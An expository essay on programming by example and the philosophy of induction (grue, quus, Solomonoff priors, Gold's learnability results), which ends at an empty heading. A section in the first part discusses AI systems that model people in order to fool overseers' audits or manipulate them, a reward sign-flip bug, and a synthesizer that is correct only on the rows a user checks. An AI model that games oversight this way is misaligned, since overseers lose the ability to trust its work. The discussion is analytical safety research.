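# Programming by example as a way to specify tasks without language

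## What it means to specify a task by example, and why anyone wants to avoid words

Programming by example is a way to give a computer a task without writing code or describing the task in words. A person shows the machine a few inputs, each with the output they want, and the machine looks for a program that turns those inputs into those outputs. It then runs that program on the rest of the inputs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes intended users such as a spreadsheet user who knows how a column of names should look but cannot write the code to reformat it, or a linguist who knows how a sentence in their native language divides but cannot program software to divide it. The best-known product is Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel.

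Most work on programming by example aims to spare people from learning to code. The method is also relevant to AI safety, where some researchers want capable systems to know as little as possible about people. A machine seems to need to understand the speaker to follow instructions in ordinary language, but not to learn a task from examples. Whether this is true depends on how fully an example specifies the task.

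### One example and the programs that fit it

A user has a spreadsheet with a column of names. They type "G" beside "Gordon Freeman" and want the rest of the column filled in the same way. The system that searches for a program that fits the example is called a synthesizer, and here it has at least four candidates. The table shows what each prints for the user's example and for three new rows.

| Program | Gordon Freeman | Alyx Vance | eli Vance | 't Hooft |
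|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of the first word | G | A | e | t |
| First capital letter | G | A | V | H |
| First character | G | A | e | ' |
| The constant "G" | G | G | G | G |

A program is consistent if it gives the right output on every example so far. After one example, all four are consistent. The target program is the one the user has in mind. If the user now types "A" beside "Alyx Vance", the constant program is no longer consistent, but the other three still are. On "eli Vance", where someone forgot a capital, the program that returns the first capital letter gives a different output from the other two. On the Dutch surname "'t Hooft", which begins with an apostrophe, all three give different outputs.

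For the row with "eli Vance", the user most likely wants "E", which none of the four programs prints. A fifth program does, by taking the first letter of the first word and making it upper case. That program also fits "Gordon Freeman" and "Alyx Vance", but a synthesizer can find it only if its builders included an operation that changes case. The set of programs a learner can consider is its hypothesis space. Builders have often fixed this set by designing a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language for one kind of task. Chan and Cotterell note that this limits expressivity. The learner cannot find a program that the DSL cannot express, however many examples the user types.

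Even two reasonable examples can leave a task ambiguous. In an interactive demo from the Technion in Israel, "John Smith" becomes "J.S." and "Alice Bob" becomes "A.B." Twelve candidate programs fit both examples, but given "Mary Jane Watson", one of them prints "M.J.W." and another prints "M.W."

Further examples rule out more candidate programs but never leave only one, at least when the possible inputs are unlimited, because infinitely many functions agree on any finite set of inputs and differ elsewhere. A synthesizer that returns one program therefore needs some basis for choosing among the programs that fit the examples. That basis is the learner's inductive bias. It might be a rule that favors shorter programs or a ranking that an engineer wrote by hand.

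When the inductive bias takes the form of a probability for each program before any example arrives, it is a prior. Chan and Cotterell write the prior probability of a program $f$ as $p^0(f)$. Once the learner has seen a set of examples $D$, the probability of every inconsistent program is zero, and the probability of a consistent one is

$$p(f \mid D) = \frac{p^0(f)}{\sum_{g \text{ consistent with } D} p^0(g)}.$$

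To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the hypothesis space holds only the four programs in the table, with priors of 0.4 for the first letter of the first word, 0.2 for the first capital letter, 0.3 for the first character and 0.1 for the constant. The example "Gordon Freeman" changes nothing, since all four programs fit it. "Alyx Vance" rules out the constant, and the other three probabilities rise to about 0.44, 0.22 and 0.33. The first letter of the first word is still twice as probable as the first capital letter, as it was before the examples. The examples only remove programs, so the ranking of those that remain comes entirely from the prior.

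This often does no harm. Chan and Cotterell measure a program's error as the probability that it disagrees with the target on a random input of the kind the user cares about. If every name in a column begins with a capital letter, three of the four programs give the same results, so the user never needs to know which one is running.

### Why anyone would want a machine that does not model people

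The user could have typed "give me each person's first initial" instead. To act on that phrase, a machine needs some grasp of what people mean by an initial, including that they would want "E" for "eli Vance" and that nobody wants an apostrophe. Such knowledge is useful and harmless in a spreadsheet. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers with posts at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out a worry about it in much more capable systems. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that could match people across a very wide range of work.

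They use "human model" broadly, to mean any model learned from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, behaviour or approval, and any model that imitates other parts of human thinking. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it. A human model captures the procedures. Their example is an accurate machine-learned predictor of whether people would approve of a described outcome. People judge outcomes with limited time and information, so a system that pushes hard for approval can produce outcomes that people approve of but do not really want. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

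Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about checking a system's work. Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators first run it in isolation on data for fake cities, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. The operators must then decide whether to use it for the real city. If the system has no model of people, it could not have aimed to look reasonable to a reviewer, so a design's reasonable appearance is decent evidence that the design is good. If the system does model people, the design may look reasonable partly because the system knows about reviewers, so its appearance is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits, and compare it to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, compares human approval to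 a test set, the data that engineers hold back from training to check the result. Approval can serve this purpose only if the system has not already optimised for it.

Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out the human model does not make the audit fully independent. When reviewers catch a flawed design, engineers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this pressure is weaker because it acts between versions of the system and not inside the system's own search. That seems right, though it means the benefit is a matter of degree.

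A bug could leave a system pursuing the wrong goal without limit. In case that happens, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the goal concerned something abstract, like solving puzzles, than human preferences, because the worst outcomes for people depend on information about people. Their simple example is a flipped sign, which turns a system that seeks what people like into one that seeks what they dislike. A commenter under the post pointed out that OpenAI had already had a small version of this problem. While engineers there were training a language model on human ratings, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the term that kept the text close to natural language, so the model kept writing fluently. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model quickly learned to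 write nothing else. The engineers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. This is one incident with a weak system, but it fits Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, because the ratings contained information about what people disapproved of and the bug trained the model to produce it.

They also argue that a good psychological model of people makes manipulation much easier, because a system can use it to predict which mistakes an overseer will make and which loopholes they will miss. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Another commenter thought this sounded like magical thinking, and asked whether a police data scientist should avoid predicting which crimes will get solved, in case the predictor came too close to a machine for committing the perfect crime. The example does weaken the quoted claim, but the argument about manipulation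 concerns systems that make plans, which a simple statistical predictor does not do.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not discuss programming by example, but two points in their post are relevant to it. They expect an AI that trains in computer-generated virtual environments to be much less likely to develop human models than one that trains on text and video made by people. They also say that doing without human models requires some way for humans, or systems that do not model them, to turn useful tasks into well-specified tasks that are independent of people. Examples seem like a possible way to do this, because the user turns the task into pairs of inputs and outputs, and the machine never has to interpret a description.

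### What the critics said, and the reply

Kumar and Garrabrant did not claim that their arguments were decisive. They wrote that it is unclear how to specify the behaviour people want, and only that behaviour, in a complex domain without modelling people. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things that people care about. Even if a system were superb at proving theorems, it would still be unclear how to get from theorems to a better future. They also conceded that the task itself reveals information about people. A transit system is for human passengers, so its specification is hard to write without some model of them. Puzzles are more abstract, but they still carry information about their designers, especially if a designer tuned them to stand in for a problem that people care about.

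Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expanded on the point about usefulness in a comment under the post, which he summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. He reasoned that each bit of information halves the set of behaviours a system might adopt, so singling out one behaviour among four equally likely ones takes two bits. People want very specific behaviour from AI systems, which takes a great many bits to specify. A system that receives and correctly interprets them all understands people well, and so has a human model, perhaps an implicit one. He concluded that a system with fewer bits will be less useful, and people will use something else.

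The information that identifies the target program can come from the examples or from the prior. If the four programs for "Gordon Freeman" are equally likely at the start, the examples must supply two bits. Under the invented prior above, the program that returns the first letter of the first word starts at 0.4, so the examples need to supply only about 1.3 bits ($\log_2 1/0.4$) to identify it. Whoever set the prior supplied the other 0.7 bits by expecting users to want that program.

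Shah's last step, from many bits about behaviour to a model of people, is stronger for some tasks than for others. A program that factors large numbers takes many bits to specify, but few of them concern what people want. Shah himself allowed a possible exception for software tools with formal specifications, though he expected their usefulness to be limited. Programming by example is close to that exception and probably has similar limits. His guess about what people would use instead also looks sound, since even research on programming by example now draws on human text. Chan and Cotterell, for example, take their prior over programs from a language model.

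A different commenter doubted that anyone could avoid modelling people even in principle, because practically any set of concepts we use is already human. Quantum field theory might be the only clear exception, and the commenter was not sure even of that. Proposals for measuring an AI system's side effects, for instance, have to group together states of the world that count as the same, and the grouping tends to follow what people value. Similarly, "word" and "capital letter" are categories from human writing, so a spreadsheet synthesizer that uses them contains some information about how people write. More importantly for programming by example, the commenter warned that pushing hard to reduce the total amount of human modelling might produce systems that do less of it, but do it implicitly, in ways that are hard to understand.

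The reply under the post was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not to be independent of everything human for its own sake. If a definition of "human-independent" leaves only fundamental physics as safe, the definition is wrong, and the remedy is to go back to the concrete reasons for concern. This framing seems better, and it gives a usable test, which is whether a synthesizer's information about people would help it fool an overseer. Being able to recognise a capital letter would not help, but being able to predict which rows of the spreadsheet the user will check would help a good deal, because the synthesizer could be right on those rows and wrong elsewhere.

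### No words, and no information about people

Programming by example avoids words in the sense that the user gives no instructions in language. This is true almost by definition, even when the inputs are text. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument would need a different claim, that the examples contain no information about people. That does not follow from the absence of instructions, and such information could still enter in three places.

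The content of the examples can reveal something about the people who made them. "Gordon Freeman", for instance, is a person's name, written in the Latin alphabet with the given name first. A large enough set of such inputs would reveal a fair amount, whatever the outputs were.

The inductive bias also contains knowledge about users. An engineer ranks the first letter of the first word above the constant "G" because users seldom want a whole column of G's. A prior taken from a language model contains far more of this knowledge, since the model learned from what people have written.

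The user's choice of examples can also convey information. The formula for updating the prior accounts for whether a program fits the examples, but not for why the user picked them. One user might fill in the top row just because it comes first. Another might scroll down to "'t Hooft" and type "H" there, which suggests that they noticed a case the program might get wrong and wanted it handled correctly. A synthesizer could use that hint to get by with fewer examples, but it would need a model of how the user chooses them.

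## The philosophical argument that examples alone never fix a rule

A synthesizer must prefer some of the programs consistent with its examples to others. For the column of names, an engineer or a language model supplied that preference. Anyone who wants to keep information about people out of the machine would want the preference to come from something neutral, such as logic or the examples themselves. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument against this possibility in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He was writing about scientific inference, but his argument is easy to restate for a machine.

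### Grue and bleen

Suppose every emerald anyone has examined so far was green. People expect the next one to be green too. Goodman defined a predicate, "grue", which depends on some future time *t*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. An emerald that someone examined last year is grue because it is green, and one that stays in the ground until after *t* is grue only if it is blue.

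Since *t* has not arrived, every emerald that people have examined is both green and grue. If a generalisation gets its support from its instances, a thousand of these emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as much as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two generalisations conflict over the first emerald dug up after *t*. The choice of blue was arbitrary, too. If the definition used red instead, the same thousand emeralds would support the prediction that that first emerald will be red.

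David Hume asked in the eighteenth century why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past. Goodman's problem arises even if we grant that it will, because the future can resemble the past in being green or in being grue, but not both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction therefore requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which we may extend from observed cases to new ones, from non-projectible predicates. *Goodman, Nelson Henry*, another encyclopedia entry, adds that a method with no such constraint risks justifying any hypothesis on any evidence.

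Whether a colour word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start from, so we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial because its definition mentions one and the meaning of "green" does not. Goodman showed this with a second predicate, "bleen". A thing is bleen if someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to mention a time to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. Examining emeralds gives us no reason to start from our words instead of theirs.

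A ban on predicates that mention times would also exclude legitimate ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang", which depends on a time but appears in good cosmological hypotheses.

### The same argument in a spreadsheet

A user types the initials for the first three names in a column. One program that fits these examples returns the initial in every row. Another returns the initial through row 40 and "X" from row 41 on. Both programs match the three examples, and both would still match if the user typed the first forty.

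Whether the second program needs an extra condition, and is therefore more complicated, depends on the operations in the synthesizer's language. Suppose one language has the operations INITIAL, which returns the initial, and EX, which prints "X". A second language has SWITCH, which returns the initial up to row 40 and prints "X" afterwards, and BACKSWITCH, which prints "X" up to row 40 and returns the initial afterwards.

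| Program | In the first language | In the second language |
|---|---|---|
| Initial in every row | INITIAL | if row ≤ 40 then SWITCH, else BACKSWITCH |
| Initial up to row 40, then "X" | if row ≤ 40 then INITIAL, else EX | SWITCH |

The two languages can express the same programs, and each makes a different one look simple.

An example in row 41 would distinguish these two programs, but it would not distinguish the ordinary program from one that switches at row 80. Hiding the row number from the synthesizer does not help much either. It rules out programs that switch at a particular row, but leaves others that depend on the text itself, such as a program that returns the initial for names of up to 14 characters and prints "X" for longer ones. This program fits both "Gordon Freeman", which has 14 characters counting the space, and the shorter "Alyx Vance".

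Users sometimes want programs of this sort. If a company lists its forty employees and then its vacant posts, a manager might well want initials in the first forty rows and an "X" in the rest. A synthesizer whose builders had removed every such program could not produce the one this manager needs.

### Quus, and doubt about the person who gives the examples

In Goodman's puzzle, the learner is unsure which rule the examples illustrate, but the teacher can know. Saul Kripke extended the doubt to the teacher in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), developing an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work.

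Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A skeptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All your past answers were correct for both functions. The skeptic admits that the suggestion is wild and asks only for the fact about you that makes it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the skeptic allows you perfect recall of everything you did, and still denies that any of it made your past answers addition. The fact must also show why 125 is the answer you *ought* to give, not just the one you will give.

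A user who has typed three initials is in the same position. They have never thought about row 41, so what made their three answers examples of the rule "the initial in every row"?

One reply is that the user would type an initial in row 41 if they got there. On this view, what people mean depends on their dispositions, or how they would respond if asked. Kripke objected that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, and a function could match addition for all the smaller ones and give 5 for the rest. This hardly matters for a spreadsheet of five hundred rows, because a patient user could answer every row. His objection about mistakes is more serious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who regularly answers 10 to "6 + 5" and 11 to "6 + 6". If what they mean is whatever they are disposed to answer, these answers cannot be errors.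 Anyone who fills in five hundred rows by hand will mistype a few, and they do not want a program that copies the typos. The program has to match what the user would count as right, and the skeptic can ask what makes an answer right.

The user might instead say that they had a rule in mind, such as "take the first letter of every name". Kripke considered a similar answer about addition, in which someone claims to mean plus because they learned to add by counting out two heaps of marbles, combining them and counting the total. The skeptic then suggests that by "count" they always meant "quount", which differs from counting for large heaps. Any rule that explains the first rule raises the same question. The problem also affects ordinary nouns. Verheggen repeats Kripke's example of "tabair" in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. The word applies to any table that is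 not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to any chair that is. Anyone who has never used the word "table" at the base of the Eiffel Tower has used it in a way that also fits "tabair".

The argument also applies to instructions in words, because people have used "every" and "first" only finitely many times, just as the user has typed only finitely many initials. If Kripke's skeptic is right, a description fixes a task no better than examples do. But if some fact about users makes their words mean what we think they mean, a similar fact may make their examples illustrate the program we think they illustrate.

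Kripke's "skeptical solution" gives up the search for a fact that settles what a person means and looks at when people accept each other's claims about meaning. We say that someone means plus if their answers agree with ours often enough. This describes ordinary practice well, but the community has also done only finitely many sums, so it lacks the same fact that the individual lacked. Wright (1984) held that, where objective meaning is concerned, the community "ultimately fares no better than the would-be private linguist".

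More recent work has returned to simpler answers. In a chapter that Verheggen summarises, James Shaw argues that people mean addition by "+" because addition is the most regular and uniform continuation of the good answers they have given so far. In another, Hannah Ginsborg argues that a person can know how to continue from their previous answers without first knowing what they meant by them. Alexander Miller rejects Ginsborg's answer in the same volume. Shaw's answer is more useful for programming by example because a machine could look for the most regular continuation. But people who grew up with grue would find a different continuation regular. Shaw treats regularity as an ordinary, intuitive concept, which may be enough to explain what people mean, but a machine would have to learn that concept or have it built in.

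Synthesizers are still worth building despite the quus argument, because for most rows the user would recognise the right output at once. That gives the synthesizer a target, whatever philosophers decide about its foundations. But an everyday version of the problem arises when a user who has typed "G" and "A" has not considered whether "'t Hooft" should give "T", "H" or "'". There may be no target yet for that row, so the synthesizer's output would settle a question the user has not.

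### Goodman's answer: the record of past use

Goodman's own answer to grue was that predicates differ in their history. People have often projected "green" from old cases to new ones and have hardly ever projected "grue". He called this record entrenchment. When two conflicting generalisations fit the evidence equally well, his rule is to drop the one with the less entrenched predicate. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out, not to the word itself, so the French use of "vert" adds to the record of "green".

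A synthesizer could follow this rule literally if its builders counted how often people had wanted each program in the past and ranked the programs by that count. A program that produces initials in every row would rank high, and one that produces them only up to row 40 would rank low. The prior that Chan and Cotterell take from a language model resembles such a count.

This should work as a way to choose the program that most users want, but it is a weak justification, because people who had talked about grue for centuries could cite Goodman's rule to defend grue with as much right as we cite it to defend green. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, a journal article that went online in 2022, concludes that the theory does not solve the problem it was meant for. The rule also has a more practical drawback, because it favours whatever people have wanted before, and the manager with forty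 employees wants something unusual.

Entrenchment is the least attractive answer for an AI safety researcher who hopes to avoid human models, because the record of what people have projected is information about people, even if it contains only counts of programs and no English.

### Quine's answer: an inborn sense of similarity

In *Natural Kinds*, the American philosopher Quine (1969) connected grue to "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds". A natural kind is a class whose members belong together, such as emeralds. On his account, a predicate is projectible if it is true of all and only the things of some kind. Green things form a kind but grue things do not, because two green emeralds are more alike than a green emerald and a blue one.

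Quine argued that some such standard of similarity must exist before any learning begins. *Natural kind*, an encyclopedia article, quotes his example from behavioural psychology, in which an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without an initial sense of similarity, all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different, and no creature could form a habit. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (Evolving Thoughts, 2012), Quine adds that this sense is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. Individuals refine it as they grow up, and science eventually replaces it with its own standards.

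The appeal to natural selection is circular. Until *t*, an animal that expects green things and one that expects grue things behave identically and survive equally often, so natural selection cannot have favored either unless we already assume that green is the regularity that will continue. Quine accepted this circularity because he thought philosophers could use the findings of science, including evolution, to explain how science is possible.

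Quine's answer shows that an inductive bias need not involve language, since animals have one. It is less clear whether the bias can be independent of people. Hacking (2007), in a later paper with the same main title, *Natural Kinds*, points out that a class may be relevant because of a fact about the stars or the nucleus of an atom, or because of a fact about the human psyche. Hubálek (2025) quotes a note in which Quine suggested that natural selection dissolves "realism and idealism into each other", which leaves open how far kinds are in the world and how far they are in us.

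Natural selection gives some reason to trust our sense of similarity about fruit and predators, because their regularities existed before anyone had opinions about them. But the initials in a spreadsheet are a human convention, so whether "'t Hooft" belongs with the T's or the H's depends on what similarity the user and their colleagues recognise. A synthesizer could have such a standard built in without being able to predict anyone's behaviour. It would then contain some information about people, but of a kind that would be little help in fooling an overseer. Builders of AI tests have tried something like this with inborn human expectations about objects and numbers.

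Engineers can also evade the problem. *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), whose filename contains the initials JMC, presumably those of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, opens by dividing philosophical problems into those that successful AI must solve and those that it must evade, and puts natural kinds in the second group. A builder who leaves SWITCH out of the language evades grue in this way. This is sensible, but the builder's judgement about which operations are worth having then becomes part of the inductive bias.

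### Simplicity, and the language that measures it

Simplicity seems a better candidate for a neutral standard because it does not seem to depend on a particular history or kind of animal. Kripke rejected it as an answer to his skeptic because simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses but cannot establish what fact they are about. Goodman's puzzle is different because the rival hypotheses are already given.

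Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, turned the preference for simplicity into mathematics in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). In a common modern version, we fix a universal computer *U*, meaning one that can run any program, and write programs for it as strings of zeros and ones, such that no program is the beginning of another. A program *p* with length $\ell(p)$ in bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability that the output begins with a string *x* is the total weight of the programs that produce such an output:

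$$P_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The Kolmogorov complexity of *x*, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints exactly *x*:

$$K_U(x) = \min \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

No program can compute this number for every *x*, so a working synthesizer can only approximate the ideal, for instance by measuring program length in its DSL.

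As an invented example, suppose the ordinary program takes 10 bits in the first spreadsheet language and the program that switches after row 40 takes 30. The ordinary program then starts with $2^{20}$ (about a million) times the weight of the other. The three examples fit both programs, so they don't change the ratio, and the machine will almost certainly print an initial in row 41. This seems to solve the grue problem.

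In the second language, the deviant program is instead the shorter one by 20 bits, so the same formula gives it $2^{20}$ times the weight of the other program. After the same three examples, the machine is almost certain to print "X".

The usual defence of the theory is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

$$K_U(x) \leq K_V(x) + c.$$

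The theorem holds because *U* can run any program, including an interpreter that makes it behave like *V*. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program that prints *x* on *V* gives a program that prints *x* on *U*. The new program is longer only by *c*, the length of the interpreter. The interpreter is the same for every *x*, so *c* does not depend on *x*. The theorem also holds in the other direction, with its own constant.

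If *x* is a million bits of data with no short description, a constant of a few hundred bits makes little difference. But in the spreadsheet, a constant of only 20 bits is enough to reverse the machine's prediction. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the difference between two measures of simplicity, because the bound may be far larger than all the information in three initials.

The choice of language matters less with enough correction. Suppose a user checks every row and corrects each mistake. A mistake is confident when programs holding more than half of the remaining weight give the same wrong output, and correcting it removes all of those programs. A target program of 30 bits starts with a weight of $2^{-30}$ and never loses it, so there can be fewer than 30 confident mistakes. In a language where the same target takes 10 bits, there can be fewer than 10. The worse language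 therefore raises the limit on confident mistakes by about 20, however many rows there are.

People use programming by example to avoid that kind of checking. They type three examples, look at the rows on the screen and trust the rest. If the screen shows forty rows, a machine with the second language will appear to make no mistakes.

Simplicity cannot determine which language is better either. Choosing the computer with the simplest design requires a language for describing designs, and in some of those languages the computer with SWITCH built in would have the shorter description.

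### How much the argument proves

Goodman's argument is decisive against a learner with no inductive bias. Entrenchment, natural kinds and simplicity are all proposals about which bias a learner should have, so they presuppose that it needs one.

The grue and quus arguments don't support the further conclusion that the bias must come from people or from words. The languages in the invariance theorem are instruction sets for computers, which no one needs to speak. A synthesizer could rank programs by how long they take to run on a particular chip. That inductive bias would reflect no human choices except those that went into the chip. It would probably rank the ordinary program above its grue-like rival, because checking the row number takes extra time.

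The same synthesizer would have trouble with the candidates that real users face. Returning the first character of a cell is simpler than finding the first letter and capitalizing it, so the synthesizer's program would print "e" for "eli Vance" and an apostrophe for "'t Hooft". A program like SWITCH would be at a disadvantage in almost any ordinary programming language. To choose between "e" and "E" after two examples, a machine needs a bias that matches what people do with names, and the most obvious source of that bias is people.

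## Proofs about which programs examples can identify

As the grue puzzle showed, a finite set of examples never singles out one program. In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold considered an easier task, in which the examples never stop coming and the learner may revise its guess after each one. He asked for which sets of programs the learner would eventually settle on the right one. The answer depends on what the examples contain and on how much the learner's builders ruled out beforehand.

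### Learning in the limit

Gold used "language" to mean any set of strings over a fixed alphabet, such as the valid product codes in a company's catalogue. A teacher chooses one language from a class the learner knows and presents examples one at a time. The learner guesses the language after each example. It identifies the language in the limit if, after some finite time, all its guesses are the same and correct. To identify the whole class, it must succeed on every language in the class and for every order of examples in which each possible example eventually appears.

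Shafer's (2021) course notes, *Language Identification in the Limit*, named after Gold's paper, illustrate this with sets of numbers. The teacher says that 6 is in the set, and the learner guesses that the set contains only 6. When the teacher adds 18, the learner guesses the multiples of 6, which also fits the next example, 60. Then the teacher says 14, and the learner switches to the even numbers. The teacher never confirms a guess, but the learner stops seeing examples that contradict it.

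The learner has to succeed whatever order the inputs come in, because a convenient order could make the task trivial. Papazov and Flammarion (2025) point out in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* that the first input could otherwise be a coded copy of the program, which the learner could read off without generalising.

### Positive examples alone

Gold compared two kinds of data. A "text" contains only strings in the language, while an "informant" labels every string as in or out. A spreadsheet user who marks rows to keep but none to discard is supplying a text. According to Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the context-sensitive languages, a very broad class, are learnable from an informant. Not even the regular languages, which a machine with fixed memory can recognise, are learnable from a text.

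The result about regular languages follows from a more general theorem. No learner can identify, from positive examples alone, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Without an infinite language in the class, a learner can succeed by always guessing exactly the set of strings it has seen so far. Once every string in the language has appeared, that guess is correct and no longer changes.

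Shafer's proof uses a lemma that Lenore and Manuel Blum published in 1975. If a learner identifies the infinite language *L*, then there is a finite "locking sequence" of strings from *L* after which no further strings from *L* change its guess. Otherwise, a teacher could alternate between showing the next string of *L* and showing strings from *L* that make the learner change its guess. Every string of *L* would eventually appear, but the learner would never settle on a guess.

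The finite set *F* of strings in the locking sequence is also a language in the class. A teacher with *F* in mind could show the locking sequence and then repeat its first string forever. All of these strings also belong to *L*, so the learner keeps guessing *L* and never identifies *F*.

The learner over-generalises, and no positive example can contradict a guess that is too large. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that this is essentially the only obstacle. By her theorem, a learner can identify a class of languages from positive examples exactly when two conditions hold. Every language *L* in the class must have a finite "telltale" subset *T*, such that no language in the class both contains *T* and is a strict subset of *L*. There must also be a program that, for each language, lists the members of a telltale.

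For example, the class of languages that each contain every positive whole number except one is learnable. A learner can always guess that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen, and it will eventually be right. Adding the language of all positive whole numbers makes the class unlearnable, because that language has no telltale. For any finite set *T* of positive whole numbers, some other language in the class is missing only a number outside *T*, so it contains *T* but is smaller than the full language.

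Even a minor choice in the design of a hypothesis space can decide whether it is learnable. Angluin showed that patterns made of fixed characters and variables, such as "Dr *x*", are learnable from positive examples when *x* stands for any non-empty text. If *x* may also be empty, the patterns are unlearnable for alphabets of several sizes. Daniel Reidenbach proved this after the question had been open for many years (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*).

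Programming by example mostly avoids this problem because an input-output pair also contains negative information. The input "Gordon Freeman" with the output "G" rules out every program that prints anything else for that name. Shafer notes that we can treat a function as a language whose members are its input-output pairs. Two different functions that each give an output for every input must disagree on at least one input, so neither function's set of pairs contains the other's. An example will therefore eventually contradict any wrong guess.

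### Going down a list, and where that fails

One simple way to learn a function from examples is to go down a list of all the functions in a class and guess the first one that fits every example so far. The textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* calls this strategy identification by enumeration. It works for many classes of functions, but it requires that some program can list all the functions in the class. Each function must also be total and computable, meaning that a program computes it and gives an output for every input.

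To prove that it works, suppose the target is number 1,000 on the list and appears nowhere earlier. Each of the 999 functions before it gives a wrong output for some input. Every input eventually turns up, so the learner will drop all 999, and no example ever makes it drop the target. The theorem sets no limit on how many examples this takes, since the first input that rules out function 999 may come very late.

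*Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues, 2014) gives the primitive recursive functions as an example of a class this method can learn. These are, roughly, the functions we can compute with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. The method can also learn the programs in a spreadsheet DSL if all of them are certain to finish.

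Gold also proved that no learner can identify the class of all total computable functions, even from input-output pairs. Let the inputs be row numbers and let every output be 0 or 1. Suppose a learner could identify every function in the class. An adversary reveals the outputs row by row. At any point, at least two functions fit everything revealed so far, one that outputs 0 in all remaining rows and one that outputs 1. The learner must be able to identify both, so it cannot keep its current guess in both cases, because one guess cannot be right about two different functions. The adversary therefore tests a copy of the learner on longer and longer strings of 0s and of 1s until one string makes the copy change its guess. The adversary then reveals that string as the real outputs and starts again.

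The learner therefore changes its guess infinitely many times. But the adversary follows a mechanical procedure that produces an output for every row, so the outputs form a total computable function, which the learner was supposed to identify.

Bienvenu and colleagues note that no algorithm can learn every computable sequence, even if the learner may switch endlessly between different programs for the same function. They trace the difficulty to programs that run forever without giving an output. No algorithm can separate these from the programs that always finish, so nobody can write the list that enumeration needs.

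This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that covers every computable task. The adversary builds its function from the learner's own code, and no spreadsheet user wants such a function. A learner without that guarantee might still succeed on all the tasks people bring to it.

A time limit restores the guarantee. Papazov and Flammarion proved that a learner can identify any function that some program computes in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Other computable time limits work as well. Their algorithm is impractical because it looks for the smallest machine that fits the examples, and the number of machines with *n* states grows faster than exponentially in *n*. They also doubt that intelligent agents usually learn from input-output pairs alone, since a teacher at a blackboard shows the steps as well as the answer.

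### What this means for someone typing examples

A learner can have found the right program without being able to tell. Lange and colleagues note that whether a learner has reached its final hypothesis is in general undecidable, so no algorithm can determine this in every case. The user therefore has to decide when to stop giving examples.

If the hypothesis space is small enough, a synthesizer can list every program consistent with the examples and run them all on the five hundred rows of the spreadsheet. If the programs agree on every row, further examples would not change the output for those rows, even if the programs differ on names that the column doesn't contain. This holds only if the hypothesis space includes the target program. Otherwise, all the consistent programs may agree on a wrong output.

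Gold's positive results also assume that the hypothesis space is fixed in advance and contains the target. No learner can identify every total computable function, so any guarantee requires restricting the hypothesis space, and the examples cannot supply that restriction.

Many cognitive scientists have drawn a similar conclusion about children, who hear plenty of correct sentences but are seldom told which sentences are wrong. Johnson (2004) describes the argument that children must therefore have an inborn, language-specific ability that keeps them from guessing too large a language. He adds that views differ about what Gold's theorem shows.

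Gold's proof doesn't show that much by itself, because its learner must succeed on every permitted order of examples, including misleading ones, and learns nothing from how often an example appears. Real learners can use frequency. Shafer suggests that children who say "goed" eventually stop partly because they hear "go" often and "goed" hardly ever. Such children still have some inductive bias, but it need not be specific to language.

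### How many examples are enough

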